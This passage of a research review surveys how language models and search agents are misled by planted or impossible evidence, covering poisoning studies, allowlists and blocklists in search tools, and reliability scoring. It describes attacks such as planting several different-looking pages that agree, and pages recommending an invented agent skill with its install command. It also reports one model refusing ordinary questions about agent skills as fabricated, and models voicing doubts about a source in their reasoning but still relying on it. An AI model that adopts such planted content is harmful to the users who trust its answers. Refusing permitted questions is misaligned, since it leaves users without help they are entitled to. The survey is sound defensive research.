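| Customers, GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 100% |
| Disease, Opus 4.5 | 74% | 75% | 84% | 96% |
| Disease, Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 84% | 88% | 97% |
| Disease, GPT-5.4 | 61% | 69% | 76% | 20% |

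Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational reader would find impossible statistics no more credible than no statistics. By that standard, these three models passed in the customer scenario, because the impossible interval did not increase the analyst's influence. The other three models gave it partial weight. A stricter reader might say the analyst should have lost influence, because someone who invents one number may have invented the rest.

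The disease scenario is the clearest case of models recognizing an error without discounting it. Opus and Sonnet nearly always identified the flaw when reviewing the claim, yet in the thread they gave the analyst more weight because of it. GPT-5.4's disease result and all the advertising results are less surprising, because in those cases the models rarely found the error even when reviewing the claim.

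Models seem to scrutinize sources somewhat more when asked about credibility than when asked for a number. In another version, the researchers asked the models which source they would rely on most, without requesting an estimate. In the customer scenario, Opus chose the analyst 94% of the time when the message had no statistics and 52% of the time when it had the impossible interval.

### Doubts in the reasoning

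The models' written reasoning suggests where they go wrong. Pradhan and Goley used another model to classify the reasoning of every model except GPT-5.4, whose API does not reveal its reasoning. In the customer scenario, Opus questioned the impossible interval 15% of the time and Sonnet 29%. When they questioned it, Opus still endorsed the analyst 65% of the time and Sonnet 48%. In the disease scenario, Opus questioned the correlation less than 2% of the time, and it still endorsed the analyst in 89% of those cases.

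In the thread with the SPI of 0.74, Opus noted that the 0.97 correlation might reflect overfitting, then cited the same correlation as a reason to give the analyst the most weight. Qwen once remarked that an interval seemed too precise, then assumed it was correct.

Most reasoning traces contained no doubt about the statistic, so writing down a doubt and then ignoring it was the less common problem. The percentages are approximate, because a human checker agreed only moderately with the classifier about which traces questioned the statistic. Endorsing the analyst after a doubt isn't always a mistake, since the analyst's method may still have been the best of the four. Even so, an auditor who finds a sceptical remark in a trace has poor evidence that the model discounted the source.

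### What a checklist changes

Pradhan and Goley tried to remedy this with three instructions telling models to check their sources. Asking the models to evaluate all sources critically had almost no effect. Asking them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent made all six models at least slightly less trusting of impossible statistics, but it also lowered their trust in valid ones. The third instruction was a checklist of exactly the right tests, such as whether the width of a confidence interval fits the sample size. This is unrealistic because the person writing the checklist has to know which errors to expect.

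The table gives the SPI before and after adding the checklist.

| Model | Valid, before | Impossible, before | Valid, after | Impossible, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

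Pradhan and Goley conclude that no instruction produced selective judgment, because every model that became less trusting of impossible statistics also became less trusting of valid ones. This seems too harsh on the checklist, which widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics from at most 0.10 to between 0.22 and 0.28 in Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 gave valid evidence almost as much weight as before, but Sonnet's SPI for valid evidence fell by 0.30, so it discounted good evidence as a filter with a high false-positive rate would. The other three models gave valid statistics more weight after reading the checklist, and Qwen and OLMo gave impossible ones more weight too.

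An instruction to check can also make a small model perform worse. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) told Gemma-4-E2B to decide, before responding, whether to answer each question, ask for clarification or reject it. The model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and it became worse at rejecting contradictory ones.

### Why the check does not happen

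Pradhan and Goley studied Qwen and OLMo with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activity. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so it could succeed only if the model represented the property similarly across subjects. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Probes for whether the analyst's method suited the question scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Probes for whether the statistics were possible scored only 0.52 and 0.56 in the thread, although they scored 0.87 and 0.88 when the model read the claim alone. (The scores for possible statistics are generous, because they also give full credit to a probe that gets every case backwards.)

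In the thread, these models probably detect that a message reads like competent analysis but don't check its numbers in any general way. This would mean they mostly never form a doubt about the numbers, which fits the reasoning traces. But the evidence is incomplete. A probe trained and tested within the customer scenario separated valid from impossible intervals almost perfectly in OLMo, so the model's activity contained some sign of the error. These probes also read the models' activity before reasoning began.

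Pradhan and Goley suggest that training is responsible. Published statistics are nearly always consistent, so training on published text does little to reward checking them. Later training did not help much. Over four stages of OLMo's post-training, the gap in SPI between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

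Madiraju's main experiment suggests another reason. Four small open-weight models answered word problems containing an added, unsupported statement. When a problem asked for a total in dollars and the added statement was that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. It multiplied and answered $42 when the statement was instead that Jones sold each item for $3. Across the models, a statement with a usable number made them 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to respond that the question was unanswerable. The models seem to check when they lack information they need, and a false passage in a retrieval system usually supplies that information.

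Madiraju acknowledges that the models' behaviour here is defensible, because someone who asks a question is entitled to set its assumptions. Someone who writes a web page has no such right, but the experiment did not test whether models treat the two differently.

### One false article among thousands

The models in the workplace thread could not look anything up. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether searching would help. They used GPT-5 to generate four miniature internets containing 15,476 articles on 77 invented websites, some reliable and some not. Their 587 questions were about invented laws, companies and events, and they removed any that GPT-5 could usually answer without searching.

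Models could search and read for up to 100 rounds, far more than they needed. The prompt warned them that some articles might contain fabrications and advised them to compare sources. In half the runs, the researchers added one false article at the top of the first search's results and changed nothing else.

| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
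| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost no questions correctly with or without the false article. The others hardly searched more when the evidence conflicted. GPT-5, for example, made 6.45 searches and page reads per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. The models' stated confidence also stayed high as their accuracy fell, so a system could not use low confidence as a signal to investigate further.

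One question was about the maximum fine for deploying an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. At least four articles contained the correct answer, $2.5 million. The false article contained the figure $8.7 million and cited an invented study. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the false figure.

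The article is harder to discount than a bare false claim because it attributes the widely quoted $2.5 million to a draft that lawmakers later amended. Four other articles giving $2.5 million would fit that account, so counting sources is not quite enough. The reader also has to check whether any other source mentions the amendment or the study.

People using the same search tool were right 98% of the time without the false article and 93% of the time with it, on 50 questions from one of the invented worlds. Annotators apparently saw each question in both conditions, so memory may have helped them a little. The comparison is small, but it shows that the available articles were enough to answer the questions.

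Shah and Ozgur suspect that models rely too heavily on the top result, but they tested only that position. They also used one simple prompt and no separate verification step, so a commercial system might do better.

### Do stronger models do better?

GPT-5 was the newest model that Shah and Ozgur tested, and results on newer ones are mixed. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write a long report. The agents were Google's Gemini Deep Research and two open-source agents, each run with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers wrote documents that supported a false conclusion. Adding one such document to what an agent could retrieve raised the share of reports endorsing the conclusion from 0% to 54.7% on average.

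Five models with access to search, including the three behind the open-source agents, had already classified every one of these documents as misleading. This shows, in a realistic setting, the gap between recognizing a misleading document and discounting it, although detection was perfect because the researchers kept only documents that all five models had rejected. Judging whether one document is misleading is also much easier for a model than writing a report from dozens.

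The false document's position in the search results hardly mattered. On average, the open-source agents adopted its conclusion 66.2% of the time when it was near the front and 64.5% when it was near the back. This counts against Shah and Ozgur's explanation, at least for these agents. Timing mattered more, and agents were most likely to adopt the false conclusion when the document arrived just before they wrote the report.

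The best evidence on stronger models comes from Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*. They gave 13 models questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one to three of the ten search results with pages promoting a particular product or service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the promoted product or service in none of its 264 cases with replaced results, GPT-5.4-mini in 0.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%.

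Within a family, the larger model usually did better. The attack success rate fell from 20.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from 6.4% for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. But differences between families were larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 21.2%, more than three times that of the small GPT-5.4-nano, so general capability alone doesn't explain the results.

Sonnet 4.6 did discount the evidence it recognized as bad. It pointed out that some results looked coordinated and answered from the others. Unlike the models in the Synthetic Web, it could also fall back on products it already knew. Prior knowledge may also explain part of a trend in Ashkinaze and colleagues' results. When a news site contradicted a correct answer, GPT-5 kept its answer 92% of the time and GPT-3.5-Turbo 58% of the time. Prior knowledge doesn't protect a model on subjects that are new to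 it, which are often the reason for searching.

Sonnet's caution also kept it from answering ordinary questions. Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, an AI agent framework. Even without an attack, Sonnet refused to give a useful answer in all ten scenarios, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered those questions well. But when three planted pages recommended an invented skill, it accepted the skill in all ten scenarios and supplied the command to install it, although the attacks in the main test had almost never worked on it. GPT-5.5, a newer model, accepted invented skills in 16 of 18 cases across three such frameworks.

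### Searching for corroboration

A filter can apply only the tests its designers thought of, while a model that can search can devise a test for the claim in front of it. For example, it can look up whether a study exists or, as with Elliott's fictional oil storage firm, who else uses a company's phone number. This is a good argument for having the model judge sources if models make such checks and act on the results.

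In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked each step ten agents took from seeing a planted page about an invented brand to making a recommendation. Agents that chose their own searches and pages were much less likely to recommend the invented brand than models that received all the material at once, but they were not consistently better at recognizing the planted evidence. An agent can avoid a bad recommendation just by finding better-supported products, but this may not protect the user when the planted page is the only one on its subject.

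Bi and colleagues also tried a prompt that urged caution, which made agents more likely to look for independent evidence about the brand. But agents that had already treated the brand as a serious candidate rarely dropped it after such a check. Their problem was therefore more how they used the search results than a failure to search.

Chen and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. Of the three more robust models they compared, DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched the most, at 4.9 times per case, and attacks on it succeeded 9.1% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 searched 2.3 times per case and GPT-5.4-mini 1.4 times, and attacks on both succeeded far less often.

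An attacker can also supply the corroboration. When Chen and colleagues planted one, two or three different-looking sources that agreed with one another, the attack success rate on Gemini 3 Flash rose from 39% to 55% to 77%. Planting more copies of a single source made no real difference. That is an improvement on the older models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, which a second copy could sway, but an attacker only has to write three pages that look different. Bi and colleagues likewise found that agents became worse at recognizing planted evidence when it came with apparent support such as ratings and certificates.

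The search may start from the false claim. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that chatbots given a question with a false premise tended to look for material that fit it. GPT-5 accepted the premise 64% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro, the best at detecting false premises, accepted it 20% of the time. The user supplied the false premise in those tests, but an agent that has accepted a planted claim could easily search in the same way.

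Checking the finished answer may also catch the error. Zhu and colleagues had a second agent, running on the same model, verify each claim in a finished report using the same collection of documents. This reduced the number of false conclusions but did not eliminate them. The choice of checker may matter. In a test by Chen and colleagues, models rated the credibility of their own answers from 0 to 1. After successful attacks on technology questions, the models rated those answers 0.61 on average, while a separate model that did not know about the attacks rated them 0.30.

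## Restricting retrieval to approved websites

Shah and Ozgur warned their models that some articles might be fabricated, but a single false article still misled GPT-5 on many questions. A system can avoid depending on the model to discount false articles by searching only websites that someone has approved in advance. Germain's hot-dog ranking would never have reached a model that could search only government sites and major newspapers. But such a system also misses every reliable page on other sites, and the restriction doesn't filter out false claims on the approved ones.

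### How a search tool enforces the list

Developers who build on Anthropic's Claude models can give them a web search tool and restrict it with a list of websites. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, as it stood in November 2026, the list can be either an allowlist or a blocklist, which excludes only the sites on it. A request that contains both gets an error. Because the list is a setting of the search tool, no instruction in a prompt or on a planted page can make an exception to it.

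The way a developer writes each entry matters. This table follows the matching rules in Anthropic's *Server tools*.

| Entry on the list | Search results it covers | Search results it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| example.com | The whole site, including docs.example.com | Other sites |
| docs.example.com | That subdomain | example.com and api.example.com |
| example.com/blog | Pages under that path, such as example.com/blog/post-1 | The rest of the site |

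Covering subdomains automatically is convenient when the approved site is a ministry with a dozen of them, but risky when it is a blogging service such as WordPress.com, where every customer can have one.

An entry with a path lets a developer admit a newspaper's news section without its readers' forum, provided the two have different paths. But this works only for search. Anthropic's web fetch tool, which opens a page at a given address, compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches anything. This is only inconvenient on an allowlist, where the tool won't open pages that it should, but a blocklist entry that keeps the forum out of search results won't stop the fetch tool from opening it.

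An organization can also set limits for everyone who uses its account. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Server tools* explains that a single request can narrow these limits but not widen them. If a hospital has approved ten sites, one of its teams can restrict a search to three of them, but a request that adds an eleventh gets an error.

The same version warns about look-alike addresses. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks identical to the Latin "a", so an address that appears to be amazon.com may belong to someone else. An exact comparison would tell the two addresses apart, so the main danger for an allowlist is that a person pastes the look-alike into it.

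When no approved page matches a search, Anthropic's tool returns an empty list. The model then has to decline or answer from what it learned in training, and the filter doesn't control which it does.

OpenAI's *web search* documentation describes a similar allowlist of up to 100 sites. If the developer leaves it out, the search covers the whole web.

A restriction may also cover less than an administrator expects. Anthropic's apps have a separate list of allowed network hosts that applies to fetching pages but not to web search, so an administrator who fills in only that list leaves search unrestricted. On OpenAI's developer forum, the post *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases* reports that blocked sites still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases with GPT-5.4-mini. This is one developer's account of a blocklist, and allowlists may not have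 the same fault, but it is a good reason to test a filter before relying on it.

Blocklists have the more basic weakness of admitting every site that nobody has listed yet, including one an attacker registered this morning. They are still useful against sites known to be repeatedly unreliable, and they reduce coverage much less than an allowlist does.

### Asking the model to prefer approved sites

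Designers can instead list the approved sites in the model's instructions. This is more flexible, because the model can still use other sites when the listed ones have nothing on the subject, but the model can also ignore the list.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference a list of trusted websites makes. It tested Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union, before Iceland's referendum, planned for 29 August 2026, on whether to resume talks about joining. The service's web search prompt named nearly 100 trusted domains and instructed the model to prefer them to blogs, opinion columns and unfamiliar outlets.

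In April 2026, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro answer 287 questions with this part of the prompt and again without it. Including it raised the listed sites' share of citations from 12% to 21%. The average answer had four or five citations, and the number from listed sites rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

Not all of the other 79% of citations violated the prompt, which allowed other reputable sources for material that the listed sites didn't cover. Still, a developer who expected the list to control the search would have been badly mistaken.

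The list may have had so little effect because the model can cite only pages that the search returns. If none of them comes from a listed site, a preference for listed sites changes nothing unless the model searches again. A hard restriction makes the search look further into the approved sites. Einarsson and colleagues did not test this explanation.

For some sources, small technical differences affected citations more than the list did. In the version of the service that reviewers assessed, none of the 287 web answers cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and its most widely used news source. In the April experiment, RÚV received 50 citations with the list and 50 without it. The experiment used the same model and questions as the assessed version, with a nearly identical prompt, but the runs took place a few days apart and the experiment collected citations in a structured format instead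 of reading them from the answer text. With a hard allowlist, such differences might still affect which approved sites the model cites, but they could not let in an unapproved one.

### Neurology questions and two approved sites

Allowing retrieval only from approved websites can improve answers considerably when those sites cover the subject well. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested three search-based models from Perplexity on 130 neurology questions. Half were factual questions, and half were about a patient's case. Each model answered every question four times using the open web and four times using only the American Academy of Neurology's website (aan.com) and the site that hosts its journals (neurology.org). Neurologists marked each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which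 system had written it.

The test took place in March 2025, so the underlying models are old by the standards of late 2026.

| Perplexity model | Built on | Correct, open web | Correct, two sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | Llama 3.3 70B, with room for more sources | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 89% |

The weakest model gained most, and its share of wrong answers fell by about a third, from 12%. The neurologists reserved "wrong" for the worst answers, including potentially harmful ones. In the two stronger models, the share of wrong answers hardly changed, so most of their gain came from turning inaccurate answers into correct ones.

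The evidence is mixed on whether the restriction helped by keeping out bad pages. Sonar's odds of a better mark were half as high when it cited a blog, news site or other nonprofessional source. But Sonar-Reasoning-Pro's marks showed no significant relationship with the kind of source it cited, and it still gained eight points with the restriction.

Another explanation is that the restriction directed the search to the answers, because the researchers had written the questions from the Academy's own guidelines, which are on the approved sites. In an earlier test with the same questions, a GPT-4o system that could read only the relevant guidelines scored within one or two points of the two stronger Perplexity models when they had the restriction, as this explanation would predict.

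Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the result, because they had paraphrased some of the questions and no model came close to a perfect score. They also tested OpenEvidence, a medical search tool that draws on a much wider collection of biomedical literature, and it answered 82% correctly. They take this as a sign that authoritative sources in general produced the gain, rather than these two sites in particular.

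The OpenEvidence result could equally support the opposite view. It scored 82%, barely more than the two stronger Perplexity models scored on the open web, so a clean collection without the examiner's textbook may have added very little. OpenEvidence does not publish its technical details, so it is hard to say how much of its score came from its sources. Masanneck and colleagues suggest a better test would be to ask the same questions with the search restricted to European neurology guidelines. Until someone runs that test, the study is good evidence for restricting a search when its designers know where the answers are, but only weak evidence otherwise.

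The researchers also planted no false pages, so their results show how the restriction copes with the ordinary web and nothing about attacks.

### An expert archive against the open web

The designers of the Icelandic service did not know where to find all the answers. Its archive is an extreme allowlist, with about 670 relevant articles from a single site. Experts wrote them between 2011 and 2013, when Iceland was last considering EU membership, and nobody has updated them since.

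Einarsson and colleagues had Google's Gemini models answer the same 287 questions once from this archive and once from an open web search. Between May and July 2026, five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers. Some answers had more than one reviewer, so there were 551 evaluations. The table shows the share of evaluations that passed each test, first for all evaluations and then for only those in which the reviewer judged that the answer addressed the question.

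| Test | Archive, all | Web, all | Archive, answered | Web, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 48.5% | 91.5% | – | – |
| Factually accurate | 71% | 81% | 89% | 85% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85% | 79% | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52% | 67% | 87% | 72% |

The archive's weakness was coverage. In 87% of the evaluations where the model failed to answer the question, it replied that the archive did not contain enough information. It was following an instruction in the prompt, and for a public service, admitting ignorance is generally better than guessing. Reviewers considered some of these replies publishable.

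Excluding unanswered questions, answers from the archive were clearly more publishable than answers from the web and drew on relevant sources more often (78% against 65%). They were also more accurate, but that difference was not statistically significant. This comparison somewhat favors the archive, because it counts only the questions the archive covered, which may have been easier.

Users care about both coverage and quality. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of evaluations in which the answer addressed the question and was publishable, which is about 42% for the archive (0.485 × 0.87) and 66% for the web. By this measure, the web was the better choice, even though more of its answers needed work.

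That measure may still undercount the web's problems. The prompt listed the trusted sites, yet reviewers flagged at least one cited source in 35% of the web answers they examined (65 of 187). Answers with a flagged source read about as well as the others and were no less likely to address the question. Reviewers were less willing to publish them, but they had seen the sources. A reader who looked only at the text would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

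The figure for the archive was 6% (16 of 262). The sixfold difference is not a reliable measure of source quality, because the review form offered different complaints for each kind of source. Reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but not as outdated. They could flag an archive article only as outdated, because editors had already approved it.

Even the 35% needs careful interpretation because it counts answers with a flagged source, and reviewers flagged only about 10% of the individual citations. Most flags also reflected one reviewer's opinion, since two reviewers independently flagged a source in the same answer only six times.

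A service can search its own archive along with other trusted sites. Several reviewers noticed that the web search had missed a better article in Evrópuvefur's own archive. The researchers had left the archive off the list of trusted sites to assess the rest of the web, and they recommend adding it when the service opens to the public.

### Approved sites where anyone can post

An allowlist approves whole websites, including any where strangers can post.

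The October 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues shows how an attacker can exploit this. They recorded which sites each of ten AI-search platforms cited most, then published articles about a concept they had made up on popular sites from that list, needing only ordinary accounts. The sites included Medium, YouTube and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Eight of the ten platforms cited the concept within a week, largely because of where they had posted the articles.

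They then repeated the test with ten more invented topics, from food to entertainment, with three posts on each. The platforms picked up nine of the ten topics, and 32% of the 2,100 answers cited one of the posts.

Although Liu and colleagues did not test an allowlist, the platforms' preference for certain sites had a somewhat similar effect. It excluded the researchers' self-hosted blog but admitted single articles on the preferred sites. An allowlist built from the sites that AI search already cites would probably do the same, so a lone hoaxer whose new domain was blocked could still get through by posting on Medium.

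How easily strangers can post on a site therefore matters at least as much as its reputation. Liu and colleagues tested this by trying to open accounts and submit harmless posts on 22 publishing platforms connected with often-cited sites. Neither step was very difficult on 15 of them, and 18 reviewed posts within minutes or with no visible delay. A few were much stricter. Yahoo accepted articles only from media partners, and Reddit required new users to build a record before posting freely and often deleted their posts.

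Commercial promoters already post on platforms that search engines trust. *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of a network that publishes material to influence AI answers, points out that such operators can do this instead of running their own sites. The posts can influence AI answers even if almost no human reads them.

Sites with stricter reputations can also host machine-written pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) checked pages cited by AI search tools for signs that a machine had written them. It classified 12% of the cited pages on Reddit as likely AI-generated, compared with 4% on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers, and 45% (35 of 78) on the *Times of India* site. Detectors make mistakes, and machine-written pages can be accurate, so these figures don't measure how many pages are false, but they suggest that a familiar site name is a poor guide to how a page was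 written.

The Icelandic reviewers' flags show the same problem on an edited news site. The news portal Vísir received eight flags, although most of the public considers it politically independent. Every complaint that a Vísir page was untrustworthy concerned an opinion piece sent in by a member of the public. The site publishes these pieces separately from its own journalism. An allowlist that specifies paths could admit the journalism and exclude the contributed pieces if their addresses differ, but whoever writes the list has to know about the distinction.

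An allowlist can't address some of the other complaints. Reviewers left 77 comments explaining their flags on web sources. In 17, they objected to partisan outlets, which an allowlist could exclude. But in 15, they said the answer should have cited a primary source instead of someone's report of it, and restricting retrieval to good newspapers would make that problem worse.

### Lists and archives that go out of date

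An allowlist reflects someone's judgment of a set of websites at the time they wrote it. It excludes every new site until somebody adds it, so it can't separate reliable new sources from unreliable ones.

A fixed archive goes out of date faster than a list of websites, because its articles go out of date too. All 18 flags on the Icelandic archive were for outdated material, and the archive has nothing about events since 2013. A list of live websites avoids this problem as long as their owners update them.

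Live sites can also change hands. If a domain's owner sells it or lets the registration lapse, every allowlist that includes it will keep admitting its pages under the new owner. An attacker who buys an approved site can therefore reach the model more easily than one who starts from nothing. The neurology and Icelandic studies were both too short to show how often this happens. Reviewing the list regularly is an obvious precaution, but it takes more work as the list grows.

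Masanneck and colleagues propose a more flexible approach, where one model chooses suitable sites for each question and a second answers using only those sites. Questions about epilepsy and drug prices could then use different lists. This would help with coverage, and the second model still couldn't use sites outside its list. But if the first model can approve sites that no person has checked, the system again relies on a model's judgment of sources, which was little better than chance in Ashkinaze and colleagues' test with news sites. Having the model choose among lists written by people would be safer, though nobody has tested either version.

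### Thin lists in small languages

Allowlists are hardest to write when there are few good sites to include, as in Icelandic, which has about 370,000 speakers. The list in the service's prompt was long, but much of it consisted of EU institutions, foreign governments and international organizations. None of its 11 "reputable news outlets" publishes mainly in Icelandic. They included an Irish fishing magazine, Reuters and the website of European Movement Ireland, which promotes Irish involvement in Europe. The same prompt included an instruction not to rely on advocacy groups for facts.

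The list omitted RÚV, Vísir and mbl.is, the main site of the newspaper *Morgunblaðið*. In the April experiment, adding the list reduced citations of Vísir from 121 to 107 and of mbl.is from 64 to 51. It therefore moved the model away from mainstream Icelandic news, though the damage was small because the list was only a preference. If the service had allowed only listed sites, all three outlets would have disappeared from its answers.

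Retrieving from the open web is also riskier in a small language. Einarsson and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network in a third of the responses tested. Later research attributed chatbots' citations of the network mainly to a shortage of good pages on obscure questions. A disputed referendum in a small country produces many such questions, and few good pages would compete with an attacker's.

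A list of approved websites made for one language or platform can't be reused for another. When Liu and colleagues compared the 20 sites that each AI-search platform cited most, the overlap between two platforms averaged only 0.20, where 1 means identical lists. It was even lower between Chinese and English platforms. A company that checks its English sources carefully may know very little about the sites its product relies on in other languages.

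### Who chooses the list

Einarsson and colleagues also have a political objection to hard restrictions for public services. An approved list gives editorial power to whoever maintains it. They think a public body should be uneasy about holding that power, because it conflicts with giving people open access to information.

The researchers used a national survey to describe the audience of each Icelandic news outlet that the service cited. Only two outlets had audiences that leaned nationalist, and reviewers flagged both, one of them more than any other outlet. The reviewers may well have been right about the quality of these sites, but a list based on their judgments would have removed the outlets whose readers were probably the most sceptical of the EU. The service was funded by the Ministry for Foreign Affairs, and a vote on EU talks was soon to take place. The researchers asked reviewers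 to judge sources by their editorial standards and ignore their politics, but concede that specialists in EU affairs could have pro-EU assumptions.

The reply to this objection is that the company running an open search also influences which sites it uses. In Liu and colleagues' data, Wenxin, Baidu's chatbot, gave 24% of its citations to sites that Baidu owns, nearly 14 times the share those sites received on other platforms. ByteDance's Doubao gave 26% to ByteDance sites, more than 13 times their share elsewhere. This may be because a company can index its own sites more easily, rather than because it favours them on purpose, but readers get the same answers either way. The Icelandic service used web search, but its prompt still contained a list of preferred sites, drawn from a doctoral student's fact-checking project. If a public body publishes its list, a broadcaster can at least see that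 it has been left out and complain.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks open search is neutral, but it doesn't fully answer Einarsson and colleagues. Leaving an outlet off an allowlist removes any chance of finding it, while a low search ranking only reduces that chance.

Excluding a source entirely also works poorly for questions about the debate itself. One reviewer flagged a source when an answer used it to support a fact, but considered the same source very appropriate in an answer about what people were saying. Of the 287 questions, 83 were about people's positions in the debate, and the service has to be able to read partisan sites to answer those well. The web prompt sensibly told the model to cite parties and advocacy groups only for their own views, but a domain filter cannot apply this rule because it can only allow or block a site for all purposes.

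Einarsson and colleagues prefer measures that leave the sources available. A service could show readers where its claims come from, use trust labels from independent experts, or let people choose which sites to search before they ask a question. They have not tested any of these. Letting people choose the sites would take the decision away from the public body, but many people use a service like this one because they don't know which sites to trust.

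## Scoring sources for reliability

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web search on whether the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French national team over President Macron's remarks on Islamist terrorism. The search can return a BBC article in which Pogba calls the story fake and an article from Iran's Mehr News Agency reporting that he quit. A domain filter can only admit or block Mehr, but a system that scores sources for reliability can keep both articles and give Mehr's less weight.

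A system can use such a score to rank passages, to weight the votes of different sources, or to tell the answering model how far to trust each passage. All three uses require a person or a program to produce a reasonable score.

### Where the scores come from

Professional ratings, such as those from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, are probably the most dependable, but they cover only the sites that someone has had time to assess. Ratings by ordinary readers are a poor substitute. Ge and colleagues' annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, but a comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings showed that they had also classed about 70% of misleading sources as trustworthy.

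A designer can instead give one score to each type of source, such as journals, government sites and blogs. A new site gets a score as soon as the system classifies it, but a journal that publishes anything for a fee gets the same score as a good one.

Software can also estimate a source's reliability from how often it agrees with other sources. This method needs no human raters, but it can give wrong estimates when sources copy one another.

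Language models can produce scores too. Ge and colleagues had a model search for information about a publisher and write a short background check. Other systems have a model rate the passage itself, which measures the passage's plausibility, not its source's credibility. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), a defence with mathematical guarantees, uses a page's search ranking as its reliability score, so anyone who can manipulate the ranking can raise the score.

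### Ranking by similarity times reliability

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested about the simplest possible rule:

score = similarity × reliability

Similarity measures how closely a passage matches the question. The researchers chose the reliability figures by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organizations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

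Suppose a blog post has a similarity of 0.80 and a journal article 0.60. With the rule, the blog post scores 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 and the article scores 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, so the article ranks first. If nobody had recorded that the article came from a journal, it would count as unknown, score 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21 and rank below the blog post.

With these figures, a user's post needs a similarity nearly 2.4 times as high as a journal article's to outrank it (0.95 ÷ 0.40). Passages that a search has already selected as good matches will seldom differ by that much, so source type will usually decide which of the two ranks higher.

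The test, published in July 2026, used 120 health documents, ten of which the researchers had written to contain false or misleading medical claims. For each of ten questions, the system retrieved the 15 most similar documents, applied the rule and kept the top five. Precision, the share of those five that were relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72, or from 24 to 36 of the 50 documents kept across all ten questions.

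This result has less to do with unreliable sources than it seems to, because the researchers defined relevance by topic, so a document could count as relevant whether or not it was true. It is also slightly odd that a rule about sources improved the match with the topic. The most likely explanation is that the on-topic documents in this small collection happened to come from highly rated types of source.

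The planted documents are the better test, and the rule did little against them. It reduced the number of top-five places they held from 16 out of 50 to 14. The number fell on four questions, stayed the same on four and rose on two. It can rise because the rule also demotes harmless documents. For example, a planted user post with a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.24, which puts it above a harmless AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.70 and a score of 0.21.

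Reranking also has to fill all five places in the model's input. If the search finds only three good documents, the other two places go to bad ones, however low their scores are. To avoid this, the system has to be able to give the model fewer than five passages.

The result is more disappointing because the test favoured the rule. Every planted document was accurately labelled "user-generated" or "AI-generated", so the system could identify the weak sources from metadata. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon point out that an attacker who knew the rule would give the documents a better label. Relabelling an AI-generated page as peer-reviewed multiplies its score by more than three. When they gave planted documents false labels, the documents were harder to keep out.

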